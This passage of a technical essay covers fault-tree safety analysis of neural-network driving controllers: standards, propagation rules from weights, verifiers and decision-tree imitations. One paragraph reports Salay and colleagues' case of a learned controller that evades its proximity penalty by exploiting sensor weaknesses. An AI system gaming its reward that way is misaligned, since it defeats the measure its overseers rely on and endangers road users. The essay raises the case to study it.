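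In Hawkins's restatement of the safety analysis requirements, developers must analyse the outputs of the AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements, to find out whether it can meet its safety requirements. They must also analyse their datasets for gaps that could lead to a violation of those requirements. A developer who can argue that looking inside the network is impracticable may therefore stop at the ports. Abbaspour and colleagues list six suitable methods, including fault trees. They say the analysis aims to detect safety-related faults and errors, find their causes and support countermeasures.

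Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off driving example gives a good reason to run both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses. The hazard is that the car offers hands-off driving on an unsuitable road. Under ISO 26262, they rated this hazard below the lowest safety integrity level, partly because the driver is responsible for checking the road. Under ISO 21448, they concluded that the same scenario needed further assessment of the remaining risk, because a collision could cause serious injury and the driver might not prevent it. They then traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software. The case is constructed and has no accident data, but it illustrates how a network can be left out of the safety analysis before anyone draws a fault tree for it.

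All three standards are under revision. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported plans to adapt the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning, with publication no earlier than 2027. The draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well systems do their job when nothing is broken. ISO listed ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

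### Do networks fail like other software?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that existing failure analysis applies to neural networks. They accept that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network layout. But these faults can only make the component give incorrect outputs more often, and most software failures also take the form of an incorrect output for some input.

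In his 2023 conference presentation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller describes the specification of an AI system as incomplete, a "specification by example". He notes that engineers find it hard to divide such a system into functional blocks that people understand, and concludes that safety assessment has to adapt to the technology.

Salay and colleagues are right about the ports, where an analyst can keep the failure modes "omission", "commission" and "too late" and leave everything downstream of the network unchanged. If a brake command is missing, the car does not slow down, whether a network or a function chart was responsible.

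Their argument does not tell the analyst how failures at the inputs reach those ports. Suppose that engineers try two networks in place of the braking controller in the radio-controlled car. Network A brakes if either of the two ultrasonic sensors reports an obstacle. Network B has learned to copy the left sensor and ignore the right one. As long as both sensors work, they agree, so the two networks give identical outputs and have identical error rates. Then the left sensor goes blind:

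| Left sensor | Right sensor | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | obstacle | brakes | brakes |
| **nothing (failed)** | obstacle | brakes | **does not brake** |
| obstacle | nothing (failed) | brakes | brakes |
| nothing (failed) | nothing (failed) | does not brake | does not brake |

The propagation rule for a missed obstacle is "both sensors miss it" for network A and "the left sensor misses it" for network B. With network B, the second sensor therefore gives the car no protection against missed obstacles. Defining failure as "incorrect output for some input" would not distinguish the two networks.

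Salay and colleagues themselves make much of the case against a simple transfer. They point out that ISO 26262 assumes a fully specified component, and that a training set breaks this assumption because it is always incomplete. They found that about 40 per cent of the standard's techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning at all. They also advise against encouraging end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering. Even if such a network contains identifiable units with distinct functions, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. That conflicts with ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), whose definition of an architecture requires identifiable building blocks.

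Zeller's two difficulties are separate, and only the lack of readable blocks comes from using a network. If engineers trained a network to release the train doors, they could still use the written rule about speed and buttons to determine exactly when it was wrong, but they would have no blocks from which to generate its propagation rules. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, though partial rules are possible, such as a maximum height of nine feet. Conventional software for recognising pedestrians would have readable blocks but still no complete specification.

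Zeller's conclusion is also milder in practice than it sounds, because his own method keeps the ports, gates and cut sets of component fault trees and adds events for the network's weaknesses. He reports that nobody yet has a way to assign probabilities to these events.

### One braking decision and four references

Developers of a learned controller could use the training data, the reward function, an expert's judgement, or the hazards of the whole system in place of a specification. Whether a given command counts as a failure can depend on which of these they use.

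Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. Another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes one second to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². The lane to the left is empty. The network commands a steady deceleration of 5 m/s², which stops the car after 40 metres.

| Reference | Correct response | Verdict on 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 m/s² | too low |
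| Reward function | 4 m/s² | too high |
| Expert's action | change lanes without braking | commission |
| System hazard | anything from 4 to about 6 m/s² | correct |

The last row follows from the stopping distance v²/2a, which here is 200/a metres. To stop within 50 metres, the car needs a deceleration of at least 200/50 = 4 m/s². The driver behind covers 20 metres before reacting and another 28.6 metres while braking. Subtracting the 15-metre gap leaves 33.6 metres, so the front car must travel at least that far before it stops. Its deceleration can therefore be at most 200/33.6, or about 6 m/s².

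In the training data, the most similar recordings show drivers braking at 7 m/s² with an empty road behind them. If the network copied them here, the vehicle would avoid the obstacle but be hit from behind. Salay and colleagues note that a trained network is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Agreement with the data therefore mostly shows that training worked, and reveals little about situations the data leave out.

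Developers can also change this reference without meaning to. Hawkins' dataset had too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so the developers merged these signs into one class. Confusing a deer sign with a cattle sign would then no longer count as an error. That is probably harmless, but merging signs that require different responses would remove a dangerous failure mode from the tests.

The reward function in this example subtracts 100 points for hitting the obstacle and, for the passengers' comfort, one point for each m/s² of deceleration. Braking at exactly 4 m/s² scores best, and it stops the car with its bumper against the obstacle. If the measured distance is one metre too long, the same policy brakes at 3.92 m/s² and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. The function also has no term for the car behind.

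Salay and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a car avoids the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that they don't detect the short distance. Such a controller performs very well by the measure of its reward function. They trace the problem to a fault in that function, an explanation that fits the existing ISO 26262 framework. But an analyst who uses the same function to define correct output cannot find the fault, just as ArChes cannot find a mistake in the chart it starts from.

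An expert can respond to situations that no dataset contains. The driving instructor in the example would move into the empty lane, so by that standard any braking is a commission failure. But another instructor might well brake. An expert's action is only one of the acceptable actions, so a network that does something else has not necessarily failed. Recordings of human drivers have the same weakness.

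Judging outputs by whether they cause the hazard gives the most sensible results here, and a fault tree already has a hazard as its top event. The hazard cannot be the only reference, because a car that never moves causes no collisions. Whether the hazard occurs also depends on the whole system, not just the network. If the network commands 5 m/s² but worn brakes deliver only 70 per cent of that, the car slows at 3.5 m/s² and hits the obstacle, although the command was fine. A command of 3 m/s² is too weak, but it does no harm if the driver notices and brakes harder.

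To get limits for the network alone, the analyst has to fix assumptions about everything else, such as working brakes and a one-second reaction time in the car behind. Methods that derive requirements from hazards do this systematically. The research literature offers limited help in choosing these assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and found that researchers rarely state their assumptions about neural components and often leave those about perception vague.

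The limits also change with the traffic. If the car behind drops back, braking at 7 m/s² becomes acceptable, so checking a command requires the true positions of both cars. ISO notes that a complete and objective description of a scene exists only in simulation, so simulation is the natural place to apply such limits. The limits give the brake port usable failure modes, which in this scene are "too low" (below 4 m/s²) and "too high" (above 6 m/s²). But if the simulated sensors all work, a network that has learned to ignore one of its sensors can still stay within the limits in every run.

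## Generating a tree from the network's own arithmetic

Like a function chart, a trained network consists of linked blocks with fixed meanings. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes the basic block, the neuron, as having weighted inputs, an activation function and one output. It adds that a network behaves deterministically if its developers train it and fix its weights before deployment, so tools can analyse it without running it. A network that keeps learning in operation would need a new tree after every update.

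The usual activation function in the networks discussed here is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. A neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ then calculates

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. The last layer of a network often leaves out the ReLU so that the output can be negative.

A generator also needs a reference for correct output. The only one available from the weights is the output the network would calculate from correct inputs, so "too high" in such a tree means higher than that value. This reference is easy to calculate, but it assumes that the network gives the right answer whenever its inputs are right.

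### Sign rules for one neuron

Suppose that a single neuron calculates a brake command in m/s²:

brake = max(0, 0.5 × speed − 0.1 × distance)

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from an obstacle, the command is 5. If the speed sensor reads 22, the command rises to 6. It also rises to 6 if the distance sensor reads 40 metres, because distance has a negative weight. For any neuron, the rules are:

- too high = (an input with a positive weight is too high) OR (an input with a negative weight is too low)
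- too low = (an input with a positive weight is too low) OR (an input with a negative weight is too high)

These rules never omit a cause of a wrong value. Suppose none of the causes listed for "too high" is present. Then every input with a positive weight is at or below its correct value, and every input with a negative weight is at or above it. No term in the sum exceeds its correct value, so neither does the sum. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the output can't be too high. The ArChes rule for an OR block has no such guarantee, as the train door example showed.

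The rules include causes that have no effect. At 120 metres, the sum in the brake neuron is −2 and the command is zero. If the sensor reads 110 metres instead, the sum is −1 and the command is still zero. Errors can also cancel. A speed reading that is 2 m/s too high adds 1 to the sum, and a distance reading that is 10 metres too high subtracts 1, so together they leave the command correct. If the distance reading is 20 metres too high, the sum changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the command is too low, even though the speed error raises it.

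A neuron's rules depend on the signs of its weights, so the program has to write them for each neuron rather than once for each type of block. This is easy to automate. The other failure modes depend less on the weights. If a sensor sends nothing, the network calculates with whatever number the surrounding software supplies, such as zero or the last reading, so an omission at the input becomes a value that is too high or too low. A late input delays the output only if that software waits for it.

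### A network with two neurons

The following network has two inputs and two neurons, A and B:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The sign rules give:

- A too high = x₁ too high OR x₂ too low
- A too low = x₁ too low OR x₂ too high
- B too high = x₁ too high OR x₂ too high
- B too low = x₁ too low OR x₂ too low
- y too high = A too high OR B too low
- y too low = A too low OR B too high

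Substituting the first four formulas into the last two gives the tree for the whole network:

- y too high = x₁ too high OR x₁ too low OR x₂ too low
- y too low = x₁ too high OR x₁ too low OR x₂ too high

Either error in x₁ can cause either error in y. This reflects how the network behaves, not a flaw in the method. The table shows the effect of raising x₁ by 0.2 at three points.

| x₁, x₂ | y before | y after | Change |
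|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 1.2, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Raising the input x₂ consistently lowers y, because it lowers A, which the network adds, and raises B, which the network subtracts.

What the tree has lost is the location. Each neuron is either on, when its sum is positive, or off, when ReLU sets its output to zero. For a given combination of on and off neurons, the network is a simple linear formula with definite directions:

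| Neurons that are on | y | Effect of x₁ too high | Effect of x₂ too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | x₁ − x₂ | y too high | y too low |
| B only | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | y too low | y too low |
| A and B | 1 − 2x₂ | none | y too low, by twice the error |
| neither | 0 | none | none |

The generated tree merges the four rows into one. An analyst could keep them separate by drawing one tree for each combination, but the number of combinations can double with each extra neuron.

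### Redundancy disappears

The sign rules contain only OR gates, so every minimal cut set in the generated tree has a single member. This is a serious problem for a network that combines redundant sensors. An example is network A in the radio-controlled car. If 1 stands for "obstacle" and 0 for "nothing", it needs only one neuron to brake on a report from either sensor:

brake = 1 − max(0, 1 − left − right)

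With an obstacle ahead, both sensors should report 1. If one sensor misses it, the neuron's sum is 0 and the car still brakes. If both miss it, the sum is 1 and the car does not brake. The correct rule for a missed obstacle is therefore "both sensors miss it", but the sign rules give "either sensor misses it".

In network B, the right sensor has a weight of zero, so it drops out of the tree. The sign rules correctly give "the left sensor misses it". At the sensor failure rate from the earlier example, the generated trees give about 100,000 failures per billion hours for network A and 50,000 for network B. Network A's actual rate would be about 21, as with the conventional controller, so an analyst comparing the two trees would wrongly choose network B.

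The AND gate in network A comes from the point where ReLU switches off. One blind sensor moves the sum up to that point but not past it. The sign rules can't represent this because they record the direction of an error but not its size.

### Why larger networks approach the worst-case rule

A path through a network starts at an input, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at an output. The path's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. In the two-neuron network, x₁ has a positive path through A and a negative path through B, while both paths from x₂ are negative. The tree preserves an input's direction only if all paths from that input have the same sign.

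Suppose that an input has k paths and that each is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The probability that all k have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k). With two paths this is 1 in 2, and with eight it is 1 in 128. A single layer of eight neurons gives each input eight paths. A second layer of eight raises the number to 64, and the probability falls to about 1 in 9 billion billion.

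Networks for real control tasks have far more paths. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). With 50 neurons in each layer, a network has 50⁶, or about 16 billion, paths from each input to each output.

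The formula does not give the probability for an actual controller, because training does not choose signs at random and paths in a deep network share weights. But sharing weights does little to make an input push the output in only one direction, because if one neuron can push the output in both directions, so can every input that feeds into it.

In a typical large network, the generated tree therefore allows any value error at any input to cause any value error at the output. For values that are too high or too low, this is the worst-case rule, which the analyst could have written from the wiring alone.

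### Networks built to be monotone

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) mentions that some researchers constrain the results of learning in advance instead of verifying them afterwards. Developers can build in monotonicity as a constraint, for example by allowing only positive or zero weights after the first layer and requiring all of an input's first-layer weights to have the same sign. All paths from that input then have the same sign.

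For a braking controller, developers might require positive first-layer weights for speed and negative ones for distance. However large the network, the tree then gives

brake command too low = speed too low OR distance too high

This is half as many causes as the worst-case rule would list for value errors, and the directions are right. But all the gates are still OR gates, so the tree does not show redundancy.

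This design cannot handle some tasks, such as steering a car around an obstacle. The car should go straight if the obstacle is far to the left, steer right if it is slightly to the left, and steer left if it is slightly to the right. As the obstacle moves from left to right, the correct steering command shifts first to the right and then to the left, so no network that is monotone in the obstacle's position can produce it.

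A network can also be monotone without being designed that way. For example, the function 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x) has one positive and one negative path, so the sign rules give both directions, but it equals max(0, x), which never falls as x rises. Finding such cases requires checking the function as a whole. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether a trained network is monotone is computationally as hard as certifying its robustness, or proving that small input changes cannot alter its answer. The same software can therefore do both. The problem is harder for networks that use smooth, S-shaped activation functions instead of ReLU, and existing checkers either do not support these networks or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

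Ladner and colleagues report that four verification tools found a counterexample to every one of 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks. This is not very surprising, since a left turn can become more or less advisable as the other aircraft's position changes.

Monotonicity near a given operating point is a weaker requirement. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes queries about this property for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Each query tests whether the estimate moves in the expected direction when the inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent from a given point. A proof that it does would justify a sign rule in that region, even if the direction changes elsewhere.

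### Bounds on the size of errors

The sign rules treat a weight of 0.001 like a weight of 10. Keeping the magnitudes makes more useful rules possible, and interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do it. The analyst gives each input a range and calculates the range of each neuron in turn.

Take the two-neuron network in a region R where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3:

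- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so A is always on.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so B is always off.
- y therefore equals x₁ − x₂ throughout R and lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

If neither input is wrong by more than 0.05, y is wrong by at most 0.1. This gives a conditional rule, which holds as long as both the correct and the actual inputs lie in R:

y is too high by more than 0.1 only if x₁ is too high by more than 0.05 OR x₂ is too low by more than 0.05.

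The general form is "too high by more than e only if the input error exceeds d in region R". In R, the tree no longer needs "x₁ too low" as a cause of "y too high".

Interval bounds can also recover an AND gate. In network A, suppose there is an obstacle, the right sensor correctly reports 1, and the left sensor reports anything from 0 to 1. The sum 1 − left − right then lies between −1 and 0, so the neuron outputs zero and the car brakes. The same calculation works with the sensors exchanged, so the car fails to brake only if both reports are wrong. As with the OR block in a function chart, this result holds only when both sensors should be reporting the obstacle.

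To use such rules in a tree, the analyst has to add the region as a condition and estimate how often the system operates in it. The failure modes also need thresholds. "Reading too high" becomes "reading too high by more than 0.05", and the elements for the sensor and the downstream component must use matching limits. Many regions and thresholds would make the tree large.

Interval arithmetic can also overestimate errors badly. If x₂ is 0 and x₁ lies between 1.1 and 1.3, the output of A lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and that of B between 0.1 and 0.3. Subtracting the ranges gives a y between 0.8 and 1.2, but y is exactly 1, because any change in x₁ affects both neurons equally. The subtraction does not account for their shared input. In a network with many layers, these overestimates accumulate.

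A Lipschitz constant gives a rule that does not depend on the region. It is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For the two-neuron network, L is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Combining the slopes in the table of on and off neurons shows that, for any inputs, y is wrong by more than 0.1 only if at least one input is wrong by more than 0.05. These numbers are the same as in region R, but the rule no longer gives a direction for x₁.

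For a larger network, an analyst can get a Lipschitz constant quickly by multiplying the greatest amplification of each layer. If each of six layers can at most double an error, the product is 64. This constant is safe to use but may be far too pessimistic, because the next layer may suppress an error that one layer doubles.

### Network verifiers

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for all inputs in a region. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains the two techniques that the leading tools combine. The tools first bound each output between two linear formulas in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the example where y is always 1, the x₁ terms from the two neurons cancel and the slack disappears. The formulas are exact for neurons that stay on or off throughout the region, and approximate for neurons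 that can be on for some inputs and off for others.

If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool divides the problem. It can cut the region in two, or treat "on" and "off" as separate cases for one of the uncertain neurons. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample. This technique is called branch and bound.

The number of uncertain neurons, those that could be either on or off, can be much smaller than the total. Akinwande and colleagues analysed a 500-neuron controller that steers a simple model of a car, and found only seven uncertain neurons in the first pass over the problem. Trees for separate regions may therefore be more practical than one would expect from the number of theoretical combinations.

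### Comparing two runs

A failure mode such as "too high" compares the output calculated from the actual inputs with the output that correct inputs would have produced. Bounds on a single run limit the difference between the two only loosely. In region R, y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so an analyst using these bounds alone could conclude only that y is wrong by no more than 0.4, even if the inputs are wrong by just 0.001.

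*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference between two runs directly. It starts from a definition that a network meets if, for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in every coordinate, the chosen output differs by at most δ. In a fault tree, this becomes the rule "the output is wrong by more than δ only if some input is wrong by more than ε".

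The method follows the differences between the two runs through the network layer by layer. The constant b in a neuron cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, so the difference in each weighted sum is the sum of the input differences multiplied by their weights. ReLU passes on all, part or none of a difference and never reverses its sign. If a neuron is off in both runs, its output difference is zero. These steps use the same reasoning as the sign rules, but also track magnitudes.

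When the bounds are too loose, Fukuda and colleagues split the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. These two cases are the failure modes "too high" and "too low" at that neuron. On 817 test problems, including some on ACAS Xu, this approach solved more and took less time than splitting neurons into "on" and "off". It can still raise false alarms, which would add causes that never occur to a fault tree.

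A program could build cut sets from such comparisons. For each group of inputs, it would check whether errors in that group alone can push the output past the threshold. The minimal cut sets are the groups that can do this and contain no smaller group that can. A network with five inputs has 31 possible groups, which is a manageable number of queries for each failure mode and region. For network A, the program would find that the car misses an obstacle only if both sensors fail. None of the verification papers discussed here generates a fault tree this way, but the necessary tools exist. Ladner and colleagues report that the standard file format for verification properties now allows one property to cover several runs of the same network, which the previous version did not.

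Networks that choose between separate commands need a different rule. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) points out, two almost identical inputs on either side of a decision boundary always get different answers. No limit on input error can therefore rule out a change of command for every input. The usual solution is to require a stable answer only where the network's confidence is high. The tree would then need "confidence below the threshold" as a condition under which any input error might change the command.

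*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies the same idea to networks built from logic gates, with inputs converted to zeros and ones. Such a network closely resembles a function chart. ArChes could generate a tree from its gates, but the tree would inherit the gaps in the rules for OR and AND.

### Which networks the verifiers can handle

The verification competition includes several networks for control tasks. The table shows their sizes, taken from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues, and the results for 2026. A query counts as decided if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

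| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Cersyve | safety certificates for several control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | steering an aircraft on a taxiway from images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |

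Three tools decided every ACAS Xu query within a limit of 116 seconds per query. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and others did not finish. The taxiway controller has only four inputs because a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The proofs therefore apply only to generated images, and the real camera could produce images that the second network does not generate.

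The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the same competition, one tool decided all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but no tool decided more than 38 of 60 queries about much smaller classifiers that the organisers had chosen for their difficulty. The size of the region and the tightness of the property matter too. For a fault tree, the regions would have to cover the whole range in which the controller operates, and the errors would have to be as large as those of a failed sensor, so proofs about tiny changes to a single image are of little use.

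Proving that a controller keeps a whole system safe over time is harder, because the proof must also approximate the physics. Akinwande and colleagues tested their program, CLIPPER, on 12 such problems. It proved safety in six of the eight problems where the safety property holds. For the other four of the 12, it calculated the range of states the system can reach. The controllers it handled included one with a single layer of 500 neurons and another with three layers of 100. Neither CLIPPER nor the five other tools could handle a quadrotor whose controller has three layers of 64 neurons, or a spacecraft whose controller has two layers of 256. In these tests, most of the approximation error came from the physics rather than the networks.

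Controllers that work from images remain difficult to analyze even when the physics is simple. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency brake that receives images from a generator network. Earlier researchers had divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For 3,868 of them, they had neither proved that the car stops in time nor found a crash in simulation. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with an argument from the car's minimum deceleration that does not involve the network. That left 2,752 cells unsettled, more than a quarter of the total.

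An analyst also has to trust the verifier, because if it wrongly reports that an input error is harmless, the tree will omit a real cause. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool decided 3,164 queries and gave one incorrect result. Another leading tool gave 94 incorrect results. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. On a set of 50 cruise-control queries, the winning tool proved 34 properties while two others reported 17 counterexamples, so the tools disagreed on at least one query. The rules gave full credit for counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which probably explains the disagreement. An analyst could guard against this by leaving a margin around each threshold.

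### Deviations and wrong outputs

Even very precise bounds describe only how the output changes when the inputs change. As in ArChes, the tree has no basic events for the component itself, so it omits failures that occur when every input is correct.

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 metres away, needs to brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the network receives correct readings but commands only 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle, and the generated tree has no event for this. If the distance sensor then reads too short and the command rises to 4.5 m/s², the tree classifies the command as too high, although the car now stops in time.

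The weights determine how deviations travel through the network, but not which outputs are wrong. A program could generate an equally accurate tree for a network with random weights.

Verifiers can find outputs that are wrong in the ordinary sense if someone states what the network should do. The ten ACAS Xu properties are such statements, written by people who knew what the turn advice was for. Of the 186 queries in the 2026 competition, 47 had counterexamples. In these cases, the network breaks the stated property while running exactly as built, with no failed sensor.

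## Recovering functional blocks from a trained network

A neuron's weights determine what it calculates but not what the result is used for. Each block in a function chart, by contrast, has a purpose, such as comparing the speed with a limit or combining two button inputs. If a trained network contains similar blocks, an analyst could look for them after training, write a propagation rule for each, and generate the fault tree as they would from a function chart.

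### What a recovered block must satisfy

Network A in the radio-controlled car contains such a block. Its single neuron outputs max(0, 1 − left − right), which is 1 only if neither sensor reports an obstacle, and the car brakes when the output is 0. Treating the neuron as a "no obstacle reported" block restores the AND gate that the sign rules lost.

To rely on a block like this, a generator needs:

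- A stated meaning. Two people should be able to agree on whether the block's output is right at a given moment. "No obstacle reported" passes this test and "responds to danger" does not.
- Defined inputs and outputs. If another neuron also read the left sensor and influenced the brakes, the rule for this one would leave out a path.
- Behaviour that holds across the operating range, including inputs that only a broken component produces. Suppose an electrical fault makes the left sensor report −1 while the right one correctly reports 1. The neuron calculates 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the car does not brake. The label is right only as long as each report is 0 or 1.
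- A check by intervention. If the analyst forces the neuron to 1 while both sensors report an obstacle, the car should stop braking. A neuron can track obstacles closely and still have no influence on the brakes.

The operating range is probably the hardest of these to recover, because recordings of normal operation contain few broken sensors. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that parts of a network that never interact on the training data can still have large weights between them. They mention that in one large language model, many connections between recovered parts went unused across millions of words and word fragments. Such connections are like links in a function chart that carry nothing in normal operation, but a sensor failure could produce the unusual combination of values that activates one.

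Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that several popular methods, including causal ones, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An analyst could at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the brake network. If an "obstacle block" turns up there as well, finding one in the trained network is weak evidence that training produced it.

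### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Engineers can also train a readable model to imitate the network without examining its internals. The usual choice is a decision tree, which is unrelated to a fault tree. It is a short program of nested tests, such as "is the obstacle closer than 30 metres?", that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known method of this kind, to make learned controllers easier to verify. VIPER records the network's action in many situations and uses a standard learning algorithm to fit the tree to these examples. Its trees were about a tenth of the size of those from an earlier imitation method and earned a perfect reward on the tasks tested.

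The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree picks the same action as the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to imitate networks that steer five to seven simulated drones. Trees that tested the 14 numbers in each drone's raw observation reached a fidelity of 78.2 per cent. With features engineers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity rose to 97.9 per cent, so people supplied much of the meaning in these trees. Each drone's tree also had about 1,800 tests, which is a lot to read.

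Farooq and Iqbal then ran a model checker on the trees, and 16 of 18 desired properties held. Because the trees imitate the networks imperfectly, the model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, though they don't claim that this makes the results conservative. As evidence that the results carry over to the original networks, they simulated those networks. For seven drones, they calculated a collision probability of 0.41 per cent, and the simulations gave 0.38 per cent. This is a good match for the overall rate in ordinary conditions, but it can't be used to identify which sensor failures would lead to a collision.

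An imitation of a network can rely on different inputs from the network itself. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by switching connections, then imitated it with a decision tree of 99 tests. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test situations, and one of the network's top three in 99.9 per cent. Scrambling the inputs showed that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, whereas the tree relied mainly on which equipment was connected where. A fault tree generated from the imitation would therefore make a failed load measurement look less important than it is for the network.

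The imitation also outperformed the network, keeping the grid running for three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 scenarios, compared with the network's 37. An analyst who used the imitation to estimate the network's failure probability would report 41 per cent instead of 63.

Other imitations do worse than the original network on some tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their networks on most tasks but earned much less reward on two simulated robots that run or walk. On a moon-landing task, the tree did better than the network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a subtler difference on a pole-balancing task. The network holds the pole almost still, while the tree jumps between a few fixed forces and lets the pole swing slightly. A fault tree based on this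 imitation could easily include rapid force switching as a failure mode of the controller, even though the imitation introduced it.

### What 99 per cent agreement leaves out

If a tree agrees with a brake network 99 per cent of the time and the network makes ten decisions a second, the tree mispredicts 360 of the network's 36,000 decisions each hour, or one every ten seconds on average. At 97.9 per cent, the fidelity of the drone trees, it would mispredict 756 an hour.

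Most of these disagreements would be harmless, for instance when the tree starts braking a tenth of a second later. But the emergency brake in the radio-controlled car fails only about 21 times per billion hours. If one disagreement in a million hid a failure to brake, the tree would miss 360,000 failures per billion hours.

Making the tree imitate the network more closely helps, but high fidelity soon becomes hard to prove. At ten decisions a second, the tree needs a fidelity above 99.997 per cent to disagree with the network less than once an hour. Farooq and Iqbal measured their tree's fidelity on 20,000 examples. Even if a tree matched the network on all of 20,000 independent examples, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it disagrees in fewer than about 3 cases in 20,000, which still allows more than five disagreements an hour.

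Perfect agreement with the recorded decisions doesn't guarantee a correct fault tree either. Suppose engineers build a decision tree to imitate network A, using recordings in which both sensors work. The two sensors' reports are always equal, so the tree only needs to test whether the left sensor reports an obstacle. It matches every recorded decision, but it describes network B, which doesn't use the right sensor. A fault tree made from it would show a single point of failure that network A does not have.

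The reverse error is more dangerous. An imitation of network B might test only the right-hand sensor and again agree perfectly with the network. The fault tree would then list a sensor that the network ignores as a cause of failure and omit the one that can disable the brakes.

The engineers would have to feed the network artificial readings in which the sensors disagree, because more recordings of normal driving would hardly help. At the failure rate used earlier, each sensor starts missing obstacles about once in 20,000 hours. A training set of 100,000 decisions, the size used for the drone trees, covers less than three hours. Two yes-or-no sensors give only four combinations to try, but a camera image has far too many, and someone would also have to decide which features of the image the tree may test.

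*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts the network into an equivalent tree, so the two do not disagree, but such a tree is the network's arithmetic in another form. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) uses rules that imitate a large language model supervising another system, and it keeps track of what the rules have not captured. A rule takes over only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and cases where the model's answers keep contradicting a rule always go back to the model. An analyst could build a fault tree in a similar way, using specific formulas where the rules are reliable and the worst-case rule elsewhere. The fault tree would need an estimate of how often the system is in each of these two regions.

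The simplest solution is to replace the network with the decision tree, so that the fault tree describes the controller actually in use. Dmitruka and Freivalds see their tree as a candidate for this, with additional safety filters because in one scenario the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent over its limit.

Even so, ArChes could get the propagation rules wrong. A decision tree equivalent to network A might read "if the left sensor reports an obstacle, brake; otherwise, if the right sensor does, brake". As a chart, this is

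brake = left OR ((NOT left) AND right)

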